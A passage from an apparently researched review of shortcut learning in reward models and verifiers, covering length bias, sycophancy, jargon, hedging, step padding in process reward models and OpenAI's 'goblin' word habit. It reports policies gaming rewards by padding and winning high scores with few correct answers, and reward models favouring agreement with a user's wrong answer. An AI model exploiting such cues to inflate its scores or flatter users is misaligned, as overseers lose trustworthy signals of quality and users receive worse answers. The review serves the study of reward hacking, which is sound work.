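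They also derived a formula for very wide two-layer networks. Let $a_i$ be the availability of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ a number that grows with its predictivity. A network with the common ReLU activation is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 whenever

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

The paper's conversion gives $\mu = 1.28$ for a feature that is right 90% of the time and $\mu = 0.52$ for one that is right 70% of the time. The network therefore favours the less predictive feature once it is about 2.4 times as available as the other. The derivation relies on several approximations, so 2.4 is not a reliable threshold for real models. The paper also proves that a linear network has no bias towards the more available feature.

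Hermann and colleagues found similar effects in images. When a circle and a square both carried information about the label, an 18-layer network relied too much on the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable cue. In photographs of birds, the network was more sensitive to the background than the background's predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved the network's accuracy on birds in front of misleading backgrounds.

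The closest equivalent in text may be how much of a reply a feature affects. Headings and bullet points change many lines, whereas a wrong sign in an equation changes one character. By analogy, layout should be more available to a reward model than the wrong sign, but these experiments didn't test text.

### Memorising the exceptions

Real cues usually have exceptions, which weaken gradient starvation. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the phrase points to the right label in 900 cases and the wrong one in 100. A model that uses only the phrase minimises its loss at a margin of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ on the 900 and −2.2 on the 100. Each of the 900 then has a weight of 0.1 and each of the 100 a weight of 0.9. The total weight is 180, compared with 500 at the start, and half of it comes from the exceptions.

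So the exceptions still push the model to change. It could learn the property, which would let it get them all right, but a large model can instead keep using the cue and memorise each exception through details that identify it.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence of this in networks trained to classify photographs of celebrities as blond or not blond. Few of the men in the data are blond, so gender is a strong cue for hair colour. Training gave extra weight to rare combinations of gender and hair colour, so that all four combinations counted equally. The researchers varied the width of the network and recorded its error on the combination it classified worst.

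The narrowest network had an error of 12.4% on its worst group in training and 25.6% on new photographs. Wide networks made no training errors, but their error on the worst group of new photographs, blond men, rose above 60%. Average accuracy improved with width, so a developer who looked only at that and training error would conclude that the wider network was better.

Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the rule that leaves fewer examples to memorise. If the cue fails on 100 examples and an imperfect detector of the property fails on 200, a model that relies on the cue has half as many to memorise. In simulations, models relied on the cue when most examples followed it and when it was less noisy than the property. When equal numbers of examples followed and contradicted the cue, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones on the examples that contradicted it.

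They prove a version of this for a linear model with many extra noise features, which the model can use to memorise individual examples. Under the theorem's conditions, at most about one example in 2,000 contradicts the cue, and the cue is much less noisy than the property. With enough noise features, the model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, compared with less than one quarter in a similar setting without them. The theorem shows that memorisation can cause the failure, but its conditions are far more extreme than those in the celebrity data.

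*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that a classifier can rely on the cue even when the property predicts every label and is easy to learn. They trained a linear classifier to sort handwritten digits into two groups, with the images in a form that allowed a perfect linear rule. They also added a two-valued cue, similar to a background colour, that agreed with the label on most training examples. The stronger this correlation was, the worse the classifier did on test data where the cue always pointed to the wrong group.

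Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failure to two kinds of skew that the correlation creates in the data. The first is geometric. Fitting many examples through the property takes larger weights than fitting only the few exceptions, so a classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the majority. The second is statistical and affects training that stops after a finite time. They prove that linear classifiers on such easy tasks don't use the cue if neither skew is present. They also ran experiments with deeper networks, which the proofs don't cover.

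A verifier that learned the phrase and memorised its 100 exceptions would score 100% in training and about 90% on held-out answers, a gap that looks like ordinary overfitting. A reward model trained for only one pass over its data may not memorise many examples, in which case this explanation would matter less.

### Counting the cost in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put the complexity of a rule and its accuracy on the same scale. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts: the rule itself, and the information needed to correct its predictions. For $N$ examples, the idealised learner chooses the rule $p$ that minimises

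$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictions. $L(p)$ counts once toward the total and $D(p)$ counts once for every example, so a simple but inaccurate rule can need fewer bits in total than a complex, accurate one on a small dataset but more on a large one.

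To see how this works for a verifier, suppose that a real check takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a cue. The cue gives the wrong label for 10% of the examples, equally often in both directions, and the check is always right. A label that the cue predicts with probability 0.9 costs $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits if it is correct and $-\log_2 0.1 = 3.32$ bits if it isn't. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

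The check saves this amount on every label, so it makes up for its extra 2,000 bits after $2{,}000/0.469$, or about 4,300, examples. On any smaller dataset, the cue gives the shorter description. Other error rates change the result:

| Labels the cue gets wrong | Labels the check gets wrong | Bits the check saves per label | Examples needed before the check wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.469 | about 4,300 |
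| 1% | 0% | 0.081 | about 24,800 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.183 | about 11,000 |
| 14% | 5% | 0.298 | about 6,700 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | never |

Training favours a cue with few exceptions for much longer, as the second row shows. The third and fourth rows add random labelling errors to 5% of the examples. If the cue disagrees with 10% of the recorded labels, the real check needs about 11,000 examples. If the cue disagrees with 10% of the true verdicts, the errors raise its disagreement with the recorded labels to 14%, and the check needs about 6,700. In both cases, the errors reduce the benefit of learning the real check.

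The last row describes labellers who are sometimes fooled. Suppose the cue and the truth disagree on 10% of the examples, and the labellers follow the cue on half of these. The cue and the check then each get 5% of the labels wrong, so the check never gains an advantage in accuracy to make up for being harder to learn.

With enough data, the learner could still switch to a rule that combines the cue and the check, predicting the label with certainty when they agree and giving even odds when they don't. This rule's loss is 0.1 bits per label, compared with 0.286 for the cue alone, so training would favour it after about 10,700 examples if combining the two added nothing to the length of the description. But however many labels it had, the learner would still give an incorrect answer with the cue an even chance of being correct, because the labellers marked about half of such answers correct.

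Marty and colleagues tested their account by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit in a coloured image was smaller or greater than 5. Colour was a simple cue, and a strip of pixels at the edge of the image was a more complex one, made up of many patterns. The team estimated the description length of a rule by training networks on growing sets of examples and adding up their excess errors, so a "simple" rule is one that a network learns from few examples. They then predicted the dataset sizes at which networks would switch from one feature to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks shifted gradually.

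In one set of experiments, the networks first relied on the shape of the digit, then switched to the pixel patterns when given more data, because these predicted the labels better. More data can therefore lead a model away from the intended property as well as towards it. Something similar might happen to a reward model trained on replies from many language models. With enough examples, it could learn to recognise each model's style and score replies by their source, if the source predicted the labels better than its own estimate of quality.

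### Why checking is hard to learn

The property a verifier is meant to check often takes several steps to compute and depends on the question as well as the answer. For example, the answer "1,776" is correct for 37 × 48 but wrong for 37 × 49. To check it against 37 × 48, a verifier has to multiply 37 by 8 to get 296 and by 40 to get 1,480, add the two, and compare the sum with the answer. A verifier needs only the answer to find a cue such as the phrase "let me double-check", and the same test works for every question.

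The closest support for this in the theory comes from a second way Hermann and colleagues varied availability. They passed a feature through up to several layers of a random network before adding it to the input, so a model had to undo more computation to recover it. The more layers the property passed through relative to the cue, the more the trained models relied on the cue. A check with many steps may be less available for the same reason, but a random network is only a rough stand-in for arithmetic or proof.

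A cue can also appear in more of the data than any one skill helps with. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* shows, in a simplified setting, that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. If a stock phrase appears in algebra, geometry and probability answers, examples from all three teach the verifier to use it, whereas knowing how to check an integral helps only with integrals. The verifier may need a different check for each kind of problem, and it has to learn each one from a fraction of the data.

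A verifier could also learn part of the full check instead of relying on the cue. In the multiplication example, it could multiply only the last digits, 7 and 8, and accept any answer that ends in 6. If the last digits of wrong answers were random, this rule would reject nine in ten of them. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, it would be right 95% of the time. Learning the rest of the procedure could then improve accuracy by at most five points. A verifier with 95% accuracy may therefore do some of the checking but skip the steps where subtler errors occur.

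### From small networks to language models

Pretraining is the biggest difference between these settings and a modern verifier. The networks in most of the experiments started from random parameters, whereas a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Marty and colleagues argue that pretraining reduces how many further bits a complex rule needs. If a language model can already multiply, fine-tuning only has to teach it to use the result when scoring. In the example above, reducing the extra bits for the complex rule from 2,000 to 200 would lower the first break-even point from about 4,300 examples to about 430.

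Pretraining can make cues easier to learn too. A language model already represents tone, format and length, and a small adjustment may be enough to turn any of these into a score. Pretraining may help more with the check or with the cue, depending on the task and the model. Even a model that can check an answer may learn the shortcut instead, because the training loss depends on the score the model gives and not on how it arrived at that score.

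The theories also disagree about what larger models should do. Depth increased the bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, and width increased the error on exceptions in Sagawa and colleagues', but the real check may be easier for a larger pretrained model to learn. The theories are also harder to compare because they measure simplicity in different ways, such as by counting pieces of a boundary, parameters or bits. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

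The weights $\sigma(-m)$ follow from the loss, so they apply to any reward model of any size trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. How much a low weight slows the learning of the property depends on the network, and the theorem about this slowing covers only linearised networks. The theories are least useful for prompted judges, because without a training set for the task there is no $N$ to put into the description-length formula.

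## Which surface cues do preference reward models reward?

Length was the first surface cue that researchers studied closely in reward models. In many preference datasets, the longer reply wins somewhat more often than the shorter one.

### Length

Always choosing the longer reply matches more than half of the preference labels in each of the three datasets used in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). It matches 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared pairs of answers to general questions. The figure is 59.6% in Stack, which pairs answers from technical forums and counts the one with more upvotes as preferred, and 63.1% in RLCD, which contains conversational replies from a language model instructed to write one good and one bad reply.

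For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then trained a policy on its scores. The average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Average scores rose too. To find out how much of the rise came from length, they sorted the replies from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bucket. If bucket $b$ holds $n_b$ replies and the average score in it rises by $\Delta R_b$, the *non-length reward gain* is

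$$\text{NRG} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\Delta R_b}{\sum_b n_b}.$$

For example, suppose short replies always score 1 and long ones always score 2. If training raises the share of long replies from 20% to 80%, the average score rises from 1.2 to 1.8, but the non-length gain is zero.

Reward gains not explained by length made up 2.0% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The Stack policy's replies were already near the maximum length before training, so it could gain little by writing more. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few length buckets held many replies from both before and after training. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the WebGPT share was 15.1%.

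Longer replies may be better, so Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close a reply came to a target length. Language models simulating human annotators then compared the trained policies' replies with those of the starting model. Policies trained on length alone won 56% of these comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned reward models.

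Even if the simulated annotators favour length, that can't fully explain the result. The longest of eight replies sampled from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these replies were longer than those of the policies trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

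Among eight replies to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward model score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, which seems high given how slightly the labels favoured longer replies. The training records partly explain this. For most pairs, the two scores stayed nearly equal, so the reward model was learning little from them. Where the scores differed widely, the longer reply usually had the higher one, even when the label favoured the shorter reply.

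In a further test, pairs were removed from the data until longer and shorter replies won equally often. On WebGPT the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the original model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation fell only to 0.62, so the imbalance in the labels was not its only source.

#### Newer models that penalise length

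Length bias has changed since then. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, along with an older one built on DeBERTa. Each problem in a set of school mathematics problems had a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. A reward model unaffected by padding should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

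The older model performed at chance on the original answers but usually ranked the padded correct answer above the incorrect one, as it would if it were choosing the longer text. Several of the newer models did worse with padded answers and sometimes scored a short incorrect answer higher. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

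A correlation between length and score does not show whether a reward model favours padding. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and still 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalised padding. This may be because longer replies in that benchmark are often better. Correcting for length can also cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), penalising length during training made the policy's replies shorter but also overconfident and less accurate.

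### Five cues in matched pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people on five cues:

- *Length* means more words for the same content.
- *Structure* means lists and numbered points in place of prose.
- *Jargon* means technical vocabulary that the question doesn't call for. In one example, a remark about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".
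- *Sycophancy* means agreeing with the user's views and praising the question.
- *Vagueness* means many general claims in place of a few specific ones.

The study used 100 questions for each cue. Most came from real users or researchers, but the sycophancy questions were generated because each had to express an opinion. GPT-4o then wrote two replies to each question, one with more of the cue and one with less, that were otherwise meant to be the same. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The vagueness questions were about language-processing research, and three of the paper's authors judged those replies.

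The team tested four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data, called Skywork. Let $M_i = 1$ if the reward model gives the higher score to the reply with more of the cue in pair $i$, and let $H_i = 1$ if most people preferred that reply. Both are 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs, the two measures are

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |M_i - H_i|.$$

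Skew is the share of pairs in which the model favours the cue, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. A good reward model's skew should be close to the human skew, which need not be zero or 50%, because some questions are better answered with a list or a technical term. But a model can match the human skew and still be miscalibrated, since the model and a group of people could each favour lists in half of the pairs and disagree about every pair.

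On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and this miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. The models favoured the longer reply in 60.1% of pairs (people did in 33.7%), the reply with more jargon in 47.5% (people did in 20.9%), and the vaguer reply in about 61%.

To interpret these figures, it helps to know how often the two would disagree if the model's choices were unrelated to people's. With a model skew of $s_M$ and a human skew of $s_H$, the expected rate is

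$$s_M(1-s_H) + (1-s_M)\,s_H.$$

If the reward models' choices about jargon were unrelated to people's, their expected miscalibration would be $0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209 \approx 0.485$. Their actual miscalibration was slightly higher, so they agreed with people about jargon no more often than unrelated choices would have.

Structure had the lowest miscalibration, at about 13%. The reward models favoured the structured reply in 89.5% of pairs, and people favoured it about as often. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, since two unrelated sets of choices with that skew would disagree in only about 19% of pairs. People may have favoured lists partly because the questions were short and came from a chatbot site, where a list often suits the answer.

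The human verdicts are noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement rates that count a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. The rate for length was 71.9%, so only about one in six of the counted verdicts was unanimous. The rate for vagueness was 85.7%, so nearly six in ten were unanimous. Some of the 39.4% is therefore disagreement with narrow majorities that another three judges might have reversed.

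The rewriting also did not always isolate the cue. In the paper's main example for vagueness, the specific reply is prose, while the vague one is a list of points with headings. A reward model that favours structure would choose the vague reply for that reason alone. The length example has a similar problem, because the longer version adds details such as how many minutes to exercise each day.

### From the labels to the scores

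Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same cues in 2,500 examples from the Skywork data. Annotators had chosen the structured reply 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

Skew records only which reply scores higher, not by how much, so the 89.5% skew for structure does not by itself show that the reward models greatly exaggerated this imbalance. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that had learned exactly the 65.5% preference would give a structured reply an extra $\log(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$ points. If the replies were otherwise equal, even this small bonus would put the structured one ahead in every pair, for a skew of 100%.

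Jargon is better evidence of a shortcut. Annotators slightly favoured replies with jargon in the training data, perhaps because those replies often came from more knowledgeable writers or differed from their rivals in other useful ways. GPT-4o's rewriting removed most of those differences from the matched pairs, and people then chose the version with jargon in only a fifth of them, while the reward models were about evenly split. Bharadwaj and colleagues add that the judges may have noticed jargon more in the matched pairs than they would in ordinary replies.

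They also calculated, for each cue, the correlation between how much two replies differed in that cue and which reply was chosen. Averaged over the five cues in the matched pairs, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. The correlations varied between cues, however, and both people and reward models strongly favoured structure.

The training labels don't explain every preference. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation between the cue and annotators' choices was about the same in the training data as in the matched pairs, where people usually chose the shorter reply. An overall imbalance towards long replies therefore can't explain why these reward models favoured length. The cause might be the underlying language models, or a pattern in part of the data that doesn't show up in the overall correlation. Comparing the four reward models can't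 show which, because they all learned from the same collection, although retraining them on counterexamples did reduce their preference for jargon and vagueness.

### Confidence, agreement and familiar style

Human preference is a poor standard when people prefer worse answers. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their five reward models on questions with known answers. In one test, they added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before the answer. They argue that hedging should raise an incorrect answer's score because it makes readers less likely to be misled, but every model favoured the unhedged version. Hedging a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over incorrect ones by 22.6% on average.

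The sycophancy test used only questions for which the reward model gave the correct option the highest score without any suggestion from a user. When a user's suggestion of a wrong answer was added to the prompt, the reward models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Agreeing with a user can be reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer, but that defence is much weaker here because each model had already scored the correct option highest.

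Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models favoured sycophantic replies slightly less often than people did. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different behaviour. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, the sycophantic reply was warmer about an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and people preferred it about half the time. Sycophancy in Fein and colleagues' test meant giving up a correct answer.

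Written principles don't necessarily remove the preference either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours. Its makers fitted the weights to judgements that Gemma, a Google language model, made using Anthropic's constitution for Claude as a guide. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for it was positive.

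Fein and colleagues also found that moving the correct option in a multiple-choice question changed the reward models' accuracy, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions. Scores also correlated with how typical a reply was of a particular language model's writing, compared with other models' writing. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, but for some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

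This fits the earlier suggestion that a reward model might learn to recognise which model wrote a reply. But scores could also correlate with style because some language models write better replies. Separating these explanations would require rewriting the same reply in another model's style and checking whether its score changed.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

The cues described so far affect whole replies or their general tone, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward in a commercial product that favoured particular words. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal habits. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

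The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and the company traced much of it to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it. Its written instructions were to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness, which explains some of the difference.

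OpenAI suspected that training had increased its models' use of "goblin" and "gremlin". It compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score the outputs with the creature words higher.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the two words became more frequent without those instructions by nearly the same proportion as with them. OpenAI attributes this to transfer within the model, which may have been reinforced when the model's outputs became training examples for later stages. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and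 pigeons had also become a habit.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI also gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

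The account leaves out what kind of verifier produced the reward. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, asks whether it was a trained reward model, a judge model or a style classifier, and points out that OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A 175% rise could mean a few extra mentions of goblins or many. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how many more points an output that mentioned goblins received, or how often such outputs won within a dataset.

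OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures in particular, or prove that the reward relied on the words themselves. Outputs that mention goblins probably contain more metaphors and jokes, which a reward for playfulness should favour. Scoring the same sentence with "goblin" and with an ordinary noun in its place would help to separate the effect of the word from that of the playful style around it, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a test.

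A goblin may even be fair evidence of playfulness in a single reply. OpenAI itself calls one "little goblin" harmless and possibly charming. The fault appears only when the same joke recurs across many conversations, and a reward that scores each reply separately cannot detect the repetition. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a 2026 forum post, says people noticed this habit because it involved a single searchable noun. The post predicts that most side effects of this kind will be harder to find, such as a shift in formatting or in how confident a model sounds.

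## Do process reward models check the reasoning?

A preference reward model gives one score to a whole reply, so its training never requires it to find the sentence where an argument fails. A process reward model scores every step, which should leave less room for shortcuts, though how much less depends partly on how developers combine the step scores.

### From step scores to one score

To choose between solutions, a developer has to turn the step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. *VersaPRM* (2025) sets out three other methods. For steps with scores $p_1, \ldots, p_k$, they are

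$$\text{minimum} = \min_i p_i, \qquad \text{last} = p_k, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i.$$

Suppose the fourth step of a ten-step solution is wrong and scores 0.1, while the other nine steps score 0.95. The minimum is 0.1 and the product is 0.06, so either would rank the solution low. But the average is 0.87 and the last score is 0.95, close to what a flawless solution would get. The model's input for the last step includes all the earlier ones, so the last score can reflect the error, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

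Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the suitable labeling method depends on what the step scores mean. A human label records whether a step is correct. Many developers use a cheaper method, Monte Carlo estimation, in which a language model completes the solution several times from a given step. The label then records whether, or how often, the completions reach the known answer. This can give a wrong step a good label if the model corrects the mistake, or a correct step a bad label if the model makes a mistake later.

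A process reward model trained on such labels predicts success, and its last score covers the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for these models, while the minimum or product of the step scores worked better for models trained on human labels or on a language model's verdicts on each step. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also found that the last score suited models trained on automatic labels better than those trained on human ones.

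A score can correctly predict that a solution's answer is right without detecting a flaw in its reasoning. ProcessBench, a benchmark where people marked the first wrong step of each solution, includes 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Skywork-PRM-7B identified 27.8% of these errors and their own model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, identified 53.9%. These averages weight four sets of problems equally, though one set has only seven such solutions. Counting every solution equally gives about 17% for Skywork and 56% for Qwen.

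Using the lowest step score as the solution's score doesn't guarantee that it comes from the middle of the solution either. For four of the open models, including Skywork's, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so the minimum was often a score for the answer.

### Removing or changing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, altered the input to reward models to find out which parts affected the score. They tested two Skywork process reward models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, one that scores steps and one that scores whole solutions. The problems came from five mathematics benchmarks, ranging from the school word problems of GSM8K to olympiad questions. For the process reward models, they used the last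 step's score as the solution's score.

They first sampled 32 solutions to each question and measured how much the smaller Skywork model's scores changed, in either direction, when they altered the question or the solution. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Substituting a different question changed them more, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. The scores also depended on having the complete solution. Removing its second half often changed them more than removing its first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them even more.

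The team then had the reward models choose the best of several solutions to each question. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Reward model | Without a reward model | Original input | Question removed | Question swapped | Second half of solution removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
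| Llama, whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama, steps, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters little. The Skywork results are weak evidence for this, because those reward models added only two or three points even when the question was included. The Llama model that scores whole solutions added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it.

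A solution also tends to repeat the facts it uses. Someone who reads "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back, so he walks 6 miles a day" can check the sum without seeing the question. A reward model that checked every step would therefore be almost as accurate without the question, except on solutions that had misread it.

The other changes should affect a good verifier. If the question now puts Jeff's office 8 miles away, a solution that uses 3 miles is wrong and should score lower. After a swap, nearly every candidate is wrong for the new question, so even a perfect verifier would do no better than random at choosing among them. This is roughly what happened with the Llama models.

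The results show that the reward model uses the question when it has one, but not how. A model could detect the altered distance by checking whether the numbers in the solution also occur in the question. That check compares surface cues, much like the earlier example of matching British and American spelling, and requires no reasoning about the distance.

### Rewording, wrong questions and invented assumptions

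In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests and also had GPT-4o reword solutions from ProcessBench without changing their meaning. They used a second check to find and discard rewrites that had changed the mathematics. They tested two models, taking the last step's score from Skywork's 7B model and the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

Rephrasing or padding a solution changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change was between −0.01 and −0.03 for both models. By this test, neither model showed the bias toward longer answers found in older preference reward models.

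The results for wrong questions are less clear. Tiwari and colleagues report that pairing a solution with an unrelated question typically cut Skywork's score by about 0.8 and left Qwen's almost unchanged. But their summary statistics give an average change of −0.20 for Skywork, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and −0.32 for Qwen. With that average and spread, at most about 15% of Skywork's scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. The average drop is also larger for Qwen than for Skywork, the reverse of the description, so the contrast between the models is unreliable until someone repeats the test.

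Altering the numbers in the question reduced scores by an average of 0.45 for Skywork and 0.85 for Qwen. Qwen's scores could therefore fall a long way, yet on either account they fell much less when the solution was paired with the wrong question. This is odd for a verifier, because a solution about Jeff's walk to work is no better as an answer to a question about the length of a rope. Perhaps the model compares details when the question and solution share a topic, and otherwise judges the solution by itself. Removing the question lowered Qwen's scores by only 0.07 on average, which fits this explanation.

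In the last test, GPT-4o inserted an unfounded assumption into a step, such as "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20". Qwen's score fell by an average of 0.78, with drops of almost the full scale for many solutions and hardly any change for others. Skywork's score fell by an average of only 0.15.

The small change in Skywork's score may not be a mistake by the standard the model was trained on. Tiwari and colleagues describe its scores as estimates of the chance of success, and an unfounded assumption doesn't affect the final answer if no later step uses it. Qwen's model is meant to locate the first error, so the same assumption should lower its minimum score. Whether Skywork's small change counts as a failure depends on whether the score is supposed to measure the validity of the argument or the correctness of the answer.

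### Longer and reordered solutions

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) found more sensitivity to form. It tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions to problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench, a benchmark of faulty reasoning steps. One change to the solutions inserted steps that only restated earlier results. Another reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, such as two separate calculations whose results are added later. A third added confident wording, such as "clearly" and "by definition".

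None of these should affect whether a solution is correct. The researchers measured how much the correlation between score and correctness fell, and how many scores rose by more than 10%.

| Model | Original correlation | Fall after restatements | Fall after reordering | Scores raised by restatements | Scores raised by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
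| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

RLHFlow's scores already had little connection with correctness, so its small changes are not a sign of robustness. Expressions of confidence had little effect on any model's correlation, lowering it by at most 0.020.

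Restatements raised nearly half of Qwen's scores, although padding had hardly moved them in Tiwari and colleagues' test. The two studies changed different things. Padding made existing steps wordier, whereas restatements are additional steps. Shihab and colleagues also averaged the step scores, and an average can rise even if the model scores every original step exactly as before. If $m$ new steps with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ join $k$ steps with an average of $\bar r$, the overall average changes by

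$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r\right).$$

Suppose six steps average 0.70 and three added restatements score 0.95 each. The average rises by 0.083, or 12%, which is enough to count as a raised score. The 0.95 scores may well be correct, since repeating a correct result is a valid step. The fault in this example is in the averaging. Adding steps could never raise the minimum or the product if the original scores stayed the same.

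Averaging alone can't explain a change in score after reordering, because the solution still contains the same steps. The average changes only if the model scores some of them differently in their new places. Part of that difference may be justified, since reordering can make a solution invalid. In a sample of altered solutions, annotators judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with restatements. The team removed the invalid solutions it found, but the annotators checked only 500 in all, so others may remain.

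In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened individual steps without changing the mathematics, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite them more wordily. The longer versions consistently scored higher, and averaging plays no part in this effect because the scores are for individual steps. Tiwari and colleagues' finding that padding made little difference in two models therefore doesn't hold for all process reward models.

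### Fluency or validity?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models are "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. They base this partly on the tests above and partly on training runs, discussed later, in which policies earned high scores despite giving very few correct answers. The conclusion seems to conflict with their finding that style hardly mattered.

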